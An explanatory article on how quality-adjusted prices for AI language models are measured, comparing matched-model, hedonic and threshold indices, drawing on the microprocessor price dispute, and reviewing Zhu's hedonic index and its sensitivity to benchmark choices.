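# Quality-adjusted prices for AI: how they are measured and when extrapolating them misleads

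## What is a quality-adjusted price, and why is the price of a token not one?

A quality-adjusted price is the price of a product after removing the part of any price change that reflects a change in its quality. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000, the same as last year's model, but runs twice as fast. The buyer gets more for the same money, so an economist who counts speed as quality will record a fall in the quality-adjusted price. Economists have made these adjustments for computers and microprocessors for decades.

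Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, are a harder case. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, observes that a new model is usually priced at launch close to the models it surpasses, so buyers get improvements mostly through new products and hardly at all through price cuts on old ones. Language models also have no natural unit of quality comparable to a processor's clock speed, so researchers have to estimate their capability from test scores.

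### Tokens and list prices

Companies that sell language models to software developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens (what the customer sends), cached input tokens (text the system recently processed and stored for reuse) and output tokens (what the model writes).

Sellers quote these rates per million tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the same $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, a lawyer who sends in a 30,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays 24 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output.

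Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer sees them. If GPT-6.2 Astra spent 4,000 reasoning tokens on the contract, the bill would rise from 28 cents to 44 cents with no change in the price per token. Customers can often choose how much reasoning to buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for one model, from low to max, all at the same token prices.

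The figures above are list prices, meaning posted prices before discounts for caching, batches or large contracts. Customers can pay much more or less. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard rates in one processing tier and at two or three times the standard rates in its faster ones, and it charges 40 cents instead of $8 for a million cached input tokens. Anthropic specifies in its rate card that promotional pricing "is not a list price". Zhu found one model with three different prices at its release, depending on where a customer bought it. Discounts to large customers are mostly private, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they have grown over time. If they have, transaction prices have fallen faster than list prices.

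Input and output tokens have different prices, so researchers usually compare models by a weighted average of the two, called the blended price. Zhu weights three parts input to one part output, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at (3 × $8 + $40) / 4 = $16 and GPT-6.2 Sol at $4. The choice of weights sometimes decides which of two models is cheaper. OpenAI has listed the older GPT-5.3 at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, alongside GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. At three to one, GPT-6 Sol is cheaper, at $4.00 against $4.81, but GPT-5.3 is cheaper for a customer who sends more than sixteen input tokens for every output token.

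An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, so several companies may sell the same model at different prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in 2025 that open-weight models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) by a year or less. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Work on AI prices often uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level.

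### Five quantities that go by the name of price

"The price of AI" can mean the price per token, the price of a fixed level of capability, the cost of a completed task, the price of the best model on sale, or the provider's cost of running a model. These can move in opposite directions at the same time.

The price per token is what appears on the invoice, and it is nearly all that matters to a buyer who runs the same prompts through the same model every month. It is otherwise a poor guide, because tokens from different models are different goods. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a 15,000-fold range in input prices in early 2026, from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, but more expensive models are not always better. Du notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, outperforms the original GPT-4, which cost $30, on most benchmarks.

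To measure the price of a fixed level of capability, one has to hold some measure of quality constant and let the model change. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond at a blended price of $7.50 per million tokens. Seven months later Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, reached the same score at $0.12. The price per token for that score had fallen to about a sixtieth of its earlier level, even though GPT-4o itself had become only moderately cheaper. The two models may still differ in quality, since models with equal scores on a science exam may differ widely at drafting a contract or fixing a program.

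Statistical agencies need quality-adjusted prices in the strict sense. To measure how much an economy produces, they have to divide growth in spending into higher prices and more or better output. If they miss a fall in the price of AI capability, they will understate growth in output by the same amount. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the prices of unchanged software products in its consumer price index and makes no statistical adjustment for quality. Forecasters also want quality-adjusted prices when they ask how soon an ability that only a few laboratories can afford today will be cheap enough for everyone.

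A business deciding whether to give a job to an AI system cares instead about the total cost of getting one acceptable result, including failed attempts. Let *c* be the spending on tokens per attempt, *k* the cost of checking each result and *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the business keeps trying until one works, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per completed task is (*c* + *k*)/*p*.

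Some invented numbers show how much the cost of a completed task can differ from the token price. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol writes 60,000 output tokens per attempt at a task and succeeds half the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra writes 20,000 and succeeds nine times in ten. Ignoring input tokens, an attempt costs 60 cents with Sol and 80 cents with Astra, but a success costs $1.20 with Sol and 89 cents with Astra, even though Astra's token price is four times as high. If a person's time to check each attempt adds $2, a success costs $5.20 with Sol and $3.11 with Astra, mostly for checking, so the token price matters little. OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at $10 and $50, stating that it had trained the model to finish tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries". That is a seller's description of its own product, and Zhu's data do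 not establish that the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task has fallen.

The price of the best model on sale matters to buyers whose work needs the most capable AI, and it has no steady trend. On the three-to-one blend, GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, GPT-6 Astra cost $20 in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $16. OpenAI's top list price is therefore about twice what it was in the spring of 2024, for a much better model. Du fits an exponential decline to the prices of flagship models and finds that it explains about 3% of their variation. Some of that flatness comes from Du's definition of a flagship as a model priced above $5 per million input tokens, which excludes any model whose price falls below that level. The OpenAI prices above were not selected this way, and they also show no steady decline.

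The provider's own cost covers chips, electricity and the other expenses of running a model. Companies rarely publish it, and outsiders cannot work it out from a price list. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that the gap reflected OpenAI's market power, since no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at $0.55, which cannot be known from the price alone. Zhu is more careful, and warns that posted prices may be far from cost because of subsidies and strategic pricing.

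Investors have the most reason to care about that gap. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg 2026, *Fortune*) presented cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for investing in AI. Whether they are a threat depends on how fast providers' costs are also falling and how many more tokens customers buy at the lower price.

### Converting between rates of decline

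Authors report price declines in at least four different units, which makes their results look more alike, or less alike, than they are. All four come from the same ratio. If a price falls from P₀ to P₁ over a year, then

- the factor per year is F = P₀/P₁
- the log rate is r = ln F, the annual change in the natural logarithm of the price, here with the minus sign dropped
- the percentage fall per quarter, q, satisfies (1 − q)⁴ = 1/F
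- the halving time is ln 2/r years, or about 0.69/r.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% per quarter. At that rate, 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, of the price remains after a year. This is a 12.7-fold annual fall, which they round to 13, and it corresponds to a log rate of 2.54 a year and a halving time of about 3.3 months. Zhu's main estimate is that the price of a token at constant capability falls at a log rate of 0.51 a year. This is about a 1.7-fold annual fall, or 40%, with a halving time of 16 months.

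Log rates are the most convenient of the four for comparisons, because they add up over time and still differ clearly when declines are steep. A ninefold annual fall is 89% and a 900-fold fall is 99.9%, but their log rates are 2.2 and 6.8. For slow declines, the log rate is almost the same as the percentage, so 0.07 means about 7% a year.

The time unit is easy to overlook. Du's decay rate for the cheapest class of models, 0.629 a year, equals a 47% fall per year, which means a halving time of 13 months. Roodman and Bye also report 47%, but per quarter, or a halving time of 3.3 months.

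Cumulative falls also need care, because a long period can make a modest annual rate look large. Du reports a 600-fold drop between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which is a little under fourfold a year. Annualising a fall measured over less than a year makes the figure larger. Epoch AI's estimates for different benchmark scores run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the top figure matches its series for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That series has four models and covers seven months, over which the fitted price falls about 53-fold, or roughly 900-fold if the same pace continued for a full year.

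### The spread of published estimates

With everything in the same units, the disagreement is plain.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Fall per quarter | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, following the same models over time | 1.07 | 2% | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Zhu, capability held constant | 1.7 | 12% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest-falling benchmark score | 9 | 42% | 2.20 | 3.8 months |
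| Roodman and Bye, average over five benchmarks | 12.7 | 47% | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest-falling benchmark score | 900 | 82% | 6.80 | 5 weeks |

The fastest log rate is nearly a hundred times the slowest. At the slowest rate, a statistician would treat AI as an ordinary service with slowly falling prices. At the fastest, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about a dollar next December. A plain average of the list prices in Zhu's data even rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

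Differences in the years the studies cover cannot account for most of the spread, even though Epoch AI's earlier figures stop in early 2025, because Zhu's two estimates come from the same price records over the same nineteen months and still differ sevenfold. Zhu attributes the disagreement among price indices to how each one holds quality constant.

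## How do price indices hold quality constant?

Three invented products show how the methods work and why they disagree. In month 0, two models are on sale: model A, with a quality of 0, at $4 per million tokens, and model B, with a quality of 1, at $8. In month 1, both are still on sale at the same prices, and model C is released with a quality of 2 at $6. The quality numbers are positions on a capability scale, so A's 0 only marks the bottom.

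The average list price is $6 in both months, although a customer in month 1 can get something better than B for less. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that average selling prices measure inflation reliably only when the goods are truly alike. In its data on notebook computers, the average price rose because sales shifted towards better models.

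### The matched-model index

A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both periods. The statistician divides each product's new price by its old one and averages the ratios. Here A's ratio is 4/4 and B's is 8/8, so the index shows no change. C has no price in month 0, so it stays out until month 2, when the statistician can compare its new price with its month 1 price of $6. If C's price stays at $6 until its seller withdraws it, its arrival never affects the index.

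The index has several versions, which differ in their weights. In *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2021), the Jevons index is an unweighted geometric mean of the price ratios, while the Laspeyres index weights the ratios by market shares in the earlier period, the Paasche index by shares in the later period, and the Törnqvist index by the average of the two. The choice of weights doesn't change the result for A and B, because both ratios equal one.

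The method works much better when sellers reprice their old products. Suppose C's arrival forces B's seller to cut the price to $5. The Jevons index is then the square root of 1 × 5/8, or 0.79, a fall of 21%. B's lower price reflects the market value of C's improvement, so the index captures it. Personal computers seem to have behaved somewhat like this around 1990. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* that the average price of models on sale fell about 11% a year from 1989 to 1992, while a matched-model index fell about 20%.

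A matched-model index also leaves out many of the largest price falls, because it drops products that disappear and averages over the survivors. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, points out that sellers tend to withdraw a product when something newer has made it obsolete, which is also when its market value has fallen most. In Pakes's data for 1995 to 1999, about 85% of the personal computers on sale in one year were no longer sold the next. Matched-model indices for those years changed little, while hedonic indices fell by about 16% to 18% a year.

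### The hedonic index

A hedonic index uses every product on sale, including new ones. The statistician first estimates how price varies with quality, and then asks how much prices have changed once quality is accounted for. The simplest version, the time-dummy index, pools both months in one regression:

ln(price) = a + b × quality + d × (1 in month 1, 0 in month 0) + error

The coefficient b is the rise in log price that goes with one more unit of quality. The coefficient d, called the time effect, is the change in log price between the months at constant quality. For the five prices in the example, least squares gives b = 0.30, so one more unit of quality goes with a price about 35% higher.

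Between the two months, the average log price rises by 0.020 and average quality rises from 0.5 to 1. At 0.30 per unit, that extra half unit of quality would by itself raise the average log price by 0.150. The time effect, d, is therefore 0.020 − 0.150, or −0.13. Since e to the power −0.13 is about 0.88, the index falls by 12%.

That calculation assumes that quality has the same value in both months, which is false here. In month 0, each extra unit of quality doubles the price. In month 1, each extra unit adds only about 22% in the best fit through the three products, because C is both better and cheaper than B. An imputation index avoids the assumption by fitting a separate regression to each month and using both regressions to price the same products.

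| Model | Fitted price, month 0 | Fitted price, month 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (quality 0) | $4.00 | $4.71 | +18% |
| B (quality 1) | $8.00 | $5.77 | −28% |
| C (quality 2) | $16.00 | $7.07 | −56% |

The result depends on which products are averaged. Pakes favours those on sale in the earlier period, here A and B, and their geometric mean falls 8%. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, average over every product on sale in either period, here A, B and C, and the mean falls 28%. That larger fall relies on a month-0 price of $16 for quality that nobody was selling in month 0.

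A single pooled regression is hard to justify over many periods because it holds the coefficients constant. Pakes tested whether the coefficients for personal computers were the same from year to year and firmly rejected it, especially for 1998, when Intel's Pentium II chip came to dominate the market. The hedonic index with separate yearly regressions fell about twice as fast that year as in earlier years, while a time-dummy index over the whole period hid much of the difference.

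A common compromise is a rolling window. The statistician pools prices from months 0 and 1, then months 1 and 2, and so on, and multiplies the resulting price ratios together. If the second window in the example gave a fall of 10%, the index would stand at 0.88 × 0.90, or 79% of its starting value. A short window lets the estimated value of quality change over time but leaves fewer prices for each estimate.

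### The threshold method

The threshold method needs no regression. The researcher picks a level of quality, finds the cheapest product that reaches it in each period, and compares the prices. At a threshold of 1, the cheapest model costs $8 in month 0 (B) and $6 in month 1 (C), a fall of 25%. At a threshold of 0, the cheapest model is A in both months, so there is no fall. No model reaches a threshold of 2 in month 0, so that series can only begin in month 1.

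One product sets the price in each period, even if few people buy it, so the series tends to stay flat and then drop suddenly. Expensive products that nobody has reason to choose, such as B in month 1, do not affect the series, whereas B's unchanged $8 price pulls the regression line up. If customers abandoned B and the statistician left it out of month 1, the pooled regression would show a fall of about 25% instead of 12%.

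All of these calculations use prices per token. Suppose A and B need a million tokens for a task and C needs three million, with equal chances of success. The task costs $8 with B and $18 with C, so the lowest cost of completing it at a quality of 1 or more stays at $8 instead of falling by 25%. C would lower that cost only if it needed fewer than about 1.33 million tokens. Running the same pooled regression on the cost per task gives a rise of nearly 2%.

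### What a hedonic index measures

*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) examines what we can learn about a market from how its prices vary with quality. It assumes a competitive market with so many varieties on sale that people can choose almost any combination of characteristics. For each buyer, a curve shows the most they would pay for each level of quality while remaining equally well off. For each seller, a curve shows the lowest price they would accept for each level at a given profit. A sale takes place where a buyer's curve touches a seller's, and the price schedule runs through all these points.

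In general, the schedule is neither a cost curve nor a demand curve, and one cannot recover either from it without more information. Rosen identifies two exceptions. If all sellers are identical, the schedule matches their common curve, and with free entry it equals the lowest average cost of production. If all buyers are identical, it shows what they are willing to pay. Outside these cases, a price for B that is twice A's in month 0 does not show that B costs twice as much to run or that most customers value it twice as much.

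Pakes drops the assumption of perfect competition and writes price as marginal cost plus a markup that depends on what rivals are selling. A new product often reduces the markup on the previous best product, so a hedonic index can fall even if no one's costs change. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises this possibility for Intel, because it dominated microprocessors and falling prices might partly reflect lower profit margins. The coefficients have no fixed meaning in this framework either. Even a negative coefficient on memory, which would suggest that buyers pay less for more memory, is not a problem if the regression predicts prices well.

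Even so, Pakes shows that a hedonic index can put a bound on a measure of welfare called the compensating variation, the change in income that would leave a buyer exactly as well off after prices change. If someone who bought a product in month 0 is given just enough money to buy the same product in month 1, they can do at least as well as before, and perhaps better by switching to something new. That amount is therefore an upper bound on what they need. If the index falls by 10%, the cost of being equally well off has fallen by at least 10%.

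The bound can be very loose. The customer who bought B can still buy it for $8, so the matched-model result of no change is a valid bound, but that customer would save $2 by switching to C. Hedonic and matched-model indices both leave out the gain to buyers who would have paid much more than $6 for C. The bound also depends on people being able to buy at the fitted prices, and in month 1 nobody sells a model of quality 1 for $5.77.

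When a product has disappeared, the argument needs an extra condition, such as Pakes's condition that every buyer prefers more of each important characteristic. The statistician can then replace the missing price with the price of a product still on sale that is at least as valuable. This is essentially the threshold method, which therefore has a basis in welfare economics, provided the quality score covers everything the buyer cares about.

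### The dispute over microprocessor prices

Microprocessors show how much the choice between these methods can matter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked their prices with a matched-model index in its Producer Price Index (PPI), which measures the prices domestic producers receive. *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018) reports that this index fell 38% a year from 2000 to 2009 and only 4% a year from 2010 to 2014.

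In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) attributed much of the slowdown to a change in Intel's pricing. Within four quarters of launch, Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001. It did the same for about 60% of the chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. By then, Intel's price list resembled the one for A, B and C.

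Nobody outside Intel could tell whether customers paid these flat prices or got growing discounts as chips aged. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only each chip's first four quarterly prices. Early prices would be the most accurate if customers got discounts, and if they didn't, old chips would sell poorly and an index without sales data would give them too much weight.

They collected Intel's wholesale list prices for 373 desktop chips introduced between 2000 and 2013, and matched 177 of them to scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times processors on standard computing tasks. They ran 13 overlapping two-year regressions of log price on log score, with a dummy for the second year, and chained the results. For comparison, they repeated the regressions with all available prices, and with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and memory in place of the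 scores.

| Average change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

While Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips, the methods gave similar results, and the official index fell fastest. After 2009, the preferred hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.54 a year and the official index at 0.06. Zhu's two estimates for AI, 0.51 and 0.07, differ by about as much.

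The table also shows a large gap between the two hedonic approaches. Byrne and colleagues attribute it to clock speed, which stopped rising after 2004 because of heat problems, while Intel kept improving performance in other ways. On their account, a regression on technical characteristics shows chips barely improving, even though users were getting steadily more from them.

Sawyer and So, economists at the Bureau, replied by rebuilding the preferred index. They got a similar result, a fall of 45% a year from 2009 to 2013, but showed that it depended heavily on which SPEC score was used. SPEC publishes a "speed" score for a single task and a "rate" score for many tasks at once, and the preferred index uses speed. Three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores sell for $117, $339 and $999. Their speed scores are nearly the same, at 73, 71 and 72, but their rate scores are 132, 183 and 328.

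In the regressions that Byrne and colleagues ran for 2006 to 2013, a chip with a 10% higher speed score sold for roughly 22% to 31% more. The regressions therefore counted each gain in average speed as a quality gain two to three times as large, which lowered the time effect accordingly. Buyers probably paid some of that premium for extra cores. When Sawyer and So used the rate score instead, the coefficient on speed dropped from nearly 3 to about 1.6, and the estimated price decline shrank to 30% a year. With both scores and seven characteristics in the regression, the decline shrank to 9% a year.

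They then tried all 512 combinations of the nine variables. The average fall was 14% a year, and the regression on the speed score alone gave the steepest fall. This is good evidence that the 42% figure is fragile, but there is little reason to trust the 14% average either, since many of those regressions leave out obvious measures of quality. The regressions with more variables fit prices much better, but a variable can explain why one chip costs more than another today without tracking how chips improve over time. There is also an unexplained conflict over the rate score, which Byrne and colleagues say gives results very similar to the speed score's. If the Bureau's calculation is correct, 30% is perhaps the best single figure, because it relies on measured performance and also counts the extra cores.

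Byrne and colleagues also argue for a steep fall without using a regression. The average launch price of their chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013 while performance rose, so they reason that the quality-adjusted price must have fallen by more than 11% a year. But the 11% figure covers only chips with SPEC scores, whose average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013. The average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. The scored chips may have come from further down Intel's range in later years, in which case the quality-adjusted price could have fallen by less than 11% a year.

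The Bureau accepted the case for a hedonic index but rejected the 42% figure. Sawyer and So built an index from PassMark scores, a different performance test, using overlapping pairs of quarters and only chips launched within the previous 15 months. They used a statistical procedure to choose which characteristics to add, testing how well each candidate regression predicted prices it was not fitted to. Their index fell about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017, and the Bureau adopted the method for desktop chips in January 2018. It planned to re-estimate the model every quarter, possibly changing the variables each time (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2018).

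In later work at the Bureau, Adams and Sawyer returned to the problem of prices that never change. An Intel chip went on sale at $182 in 2015, and its faster replacement in 2017 also cost $182, so a matched-model index would show no price change. They simulated such markets, based on Intel's real prices, to see which hedonic formula works best. In small samples, the plain time-dummy index had the smallest errors of any hedonic index they tested, even when they measured its errors against the value a different formula gives for the whole market. Its assumption of constant coefficients introduces some bias, but its estimates vary less from sample to sample. Versions with extra terms for products entering and leaving the market became more accurate only with about 500 observations or more. In one simulation, where prices were falling by only about 1% a quarter, the matched-model estimate of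 zero change was often closer to the truth than any of the hedonic estimates.

Adams and Sawyer also cite research that found that prices for mobile phones and cloud computing (processing power rented over the internet) change mainly when a new product replaces an old one. Zhu describes much the same pattern for language models.

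## What do hedonic indices find for AI?

Zhu's hedonic index of AI prices is the most detailed. Its main estimate is that quality-adjusted prices fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with 0.07 in a matched-model index. The main estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 0.11 to 0.89, and depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure capability.

### Where the prices and scores come from

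Zhu collected 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Companies overwrite their price pages when prices change, so the history comes mostly from copies saved by the Internet Archive. The most useful copies are of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on price and performance. The code of these pages contains thousands of prices that never appeared in the visible text. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and found no errors, but all 40 came from the latest month's live pages, so the check doesn't cover prices from archived pages.

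The capability data consist of 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran the tests behind 23% of the scores, other organisations' leaderboards supplied 34%, and the models' own developers reported 26%. The origin of the remaining 17% is unknown. Only 500 models have both a price and a capability estimate, so the index uses fewer than a sixth of the models with prices.

### Turning test scores into one number

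No benchmark covers all of these models. Developers stopped reporting some of the older tests once their models did well on them, and few people go back to run old models on new tests. Zhu gets round this with an item-response model, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that

logit(score) = a × (θ − d) + error

where the logit of a score *s*, written as a proportion, is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The number θ is the AI model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores. To fix the scale, Zhu sets *a* = 1 and *d* = 0 for GPQA Diamond.

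A score of 73% on GPQA Diamond has a logit of about 1, so on that evidence alone the AI model would have a θ of 1. On a harder benchmark with *d* = 2 and *a* = 1.5, the formula predicts that the same AI model would have a logit of 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −1.5, or a score of 18%. If it scored 30% instead, the estimate of θ would rise a little.

To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, the method needs anchor benchmarks, tests that both old and new models have taken. Zhu required at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and enough variation among the later scores to tell newer models apart. Ten benchmarks qualified:

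- GPQA Diamond
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects
- ARC, school science questions
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense
- MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, two sets of competition mathematics
- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks
- METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete.

Some of these links between old and new rely on few scores for recent models. WinoGrande has 126 scores for models from before July 2024 and 11 for later ones, and HellaSwag has 97 and 10. Zhu fits the ten anchors first, then holds their difficulty and discrimination fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new test with a handful of scores from distorting the whole scale, but it also means any fault in an anchor directly affects the capability estimates.

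### From capability to a price index

The price regression is a time-dummy regression of the blended price, with θ as the measure of quality. Each observation is one model's listing with one provider in one month. Zhu runs the regression on a rolling 13-month window, keeps only the change between the last two months of each window, and adds these changes together. The index begins in January 2025 because the first window uses up the data from February 2024 to January 2025.

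Zhu calls β, the coefficient on capability, the price gradient. It changes too much over the whole period for a single regression. When Zhu treats the capability estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs about 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

The change in the index from one month to the next splits exactly into two parts:

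change in index (log) = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The first part is the price term and the second is the quality term. Average list prices rose by about 7% a year, so the price term is positive. The quality term must therefore account for more than the whole decline, at about 0.58 a year (0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51).

### The fall between January 2025 and July 2026

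A log rate of 0.51 over 18 months means the index fell by a little over half. Two of the 18 monthly changes, both in months when new models entered the market, make up half of the total decline. If the series starts in February 2025 instead of January, the rate drops to 0.43.

The index also stopped falling. From the end of 2025 to July 2026, its monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. Nearly all the evidence of decline therefore comes from 2025, when the index fell by about 56% in eleven months. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short period is no basis for forecasting later months.

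Zhu registered the main choices in advance and reports fifteen versions of the index, thirteen of which fall faster than the matched-model index. These are some of them:

| Version | Months covered | Log rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 13-month window, equal parts input and output | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.83) |
| 13-month window, ten parts input to one output | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.91) |
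| 13-month window, comparing prices within each provider | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 0.60 (0.25 to 0.90) |
| 7-month window | Jul 2024–Jul 2026 | 0.31 (−0.18 to 0.80) |
| One regression for the whole period | Feb 2024–Jul 2026 | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.62) |
| 25-month window | Jan 2026–Jul 2026 | −0.06 (−0.48 to 0.33) |

Changing how input and output prices are blended makes little difference. The index falls slightly faster within providers (third row), so cheaper companies joining the market can't be the only reason it fell. The two versions that include data from 2024 show slower declines, with intervals that include zero. The last row covers only 2026, and its negative sign means the index rose slightly.

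Uncertainty about capability affects the result more than any of these choices. In the main estimate, Zhu draws 20 random values of θ for each model from the range consistent with its scores, computes the index with each set and averages the results. Treating the best estimates of θ as exact gives a much faster fall of 0.89 a year. A third method, regression calibration, gives a result between these two. It replaces each estimate with the model's expected true capability given that estimate, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time.

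The random draws give the lowest rate because they add noise to each model's position on the scale, and noise in an explanatory variable flattens a regression line. A flatter line means a lower value for each unit of capability, which makes the quality term smaller. If the capability scale itself is sound, this is some reason to suspect that 0.51 is too low. Zhu doesn't claim to know which of the three treatments is right.

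### Why the first version reported 0.73

The first version of the paper, dated September 2026, gave a log rate of 0.73 and used data up to August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages, and Zhu later found that this change of source had caused that month's fall. Only nine of July's 295 listings seemed to remain among August's 242, mostly because the live pages identified the same products differently. Among the 203 models that had a price in both months, the median price change was zero.

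The two rates imply that the index fell by about a third in August alone. The November revision ends the series in July. The rule Zhu had set in advance favoured keeping August, so the decision to drop it came after Zhu had seen the data. Still, a fall of a third in one month is hard to defend when most prices hadn't moved. The revision also withdraws a claim about the price of a completed task that the data could not establish.

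This episode also shows that a rolling hedonic index can show a price change when only the set of observed products has changed, because it uses every listing. A matched-model index would have changed little in August because there were almost no products to compare.

### Checking the capability scale for contamination

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and from there in the text that developers use to train new models. A model trained on the questions will score above its real ability. This is called contamination, and it would make newer models look more capable than they are.

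Zhu tests for it with a method that examiners use to find unfair questions. If one group of pupils does better on a question than its results on other questions would predict, something other than ability is probably helping that group. In Zhu's version, the groups are sets of AI models and each question is a whole benchmark. Zhu planned to compare models released before a benchmark was published, which could not have trained on it, with models released afterwards. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, because nearly every model in the data came out after the benchmark. For example, all 215 usable MMLU scores belong to models released after MMLU.

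Zhu's second test compares models by the calendar year of their release. It covers nine anchors and adjusts for scores bunching near 100%. Six anchors show signs of a problem: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways. For example, developers may have started to train more heavily on school mathematics, which would raise GSM8K scores even if no test questions had leaked.

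The other four anchors aren't clearly sound either. The planned before-and-after test did work for WeirdML, METR's time horizons and OTIS Mock AIME, and it flagged all three. MATH Level 5 is the only anchor that wasn't flagged, but only one of the two tests could check it.

Other parts of the audit are more reassuring. The capability scale agrees fairly well with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across 69 models. It agrees more closely, at 0.93, with Epoch AI's capability index, although both use many of the same scores. Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. The estimates are also most precise for the best models, because laboratories and leaderboards test those most. But it is still unclear whether capability is one quantity, since models that do well on GSM8K don't reliably do well on the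 older knowledge tests.

### Same ranking, different price index

To see how much the six suspect anchor tests matter, Zhu rebuilt the capability scale without them. The ranking of models, which is the usual standard for AI leaderboards, hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two scales is 0.998 across 496 models. But with the capability estimates treated as exact, the log rate fell from 0.89 to 0.38.

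In an invented example, a company sells a small model at $2 and a large one at $8. A month later, it replaces both with better versions at the same prices. Two capability scales rank the four models in the same order but space them differently.

| Model | Price | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old small | $2 | 0 | 0 |
| New small | $2 | 1 | 1 |
| Old large | $8 | 2 | 4 |
| New large | $8 | 3 | 5 |

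On both scales, the new versions are one unit better than the old ones. On the first scale, the large model is two units above the small one and costs four times as much, so price doubles with each unit. One more unit for the same money is therefore a 50% fall in the quality-adjusted price. On the second scale, the same fourfold price difference is spread over four units, so price rises by only 41% with each unit, and a one-unit improvement is a 29% fall. In logs, the fall is half as large on the second scale (0.35 rather than 0.69), even though both scales rank the models in the same order.

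Stretching a scale evenly doesn't affect the index. If every number on the first scale were twice as large, the improvement would be two units, each unit would add half as much to the log price, and the index would still fall by 50%. Only uneven changes affect it, because they shift the distance between old and new models relative to the distance between cheap and expensive ones.

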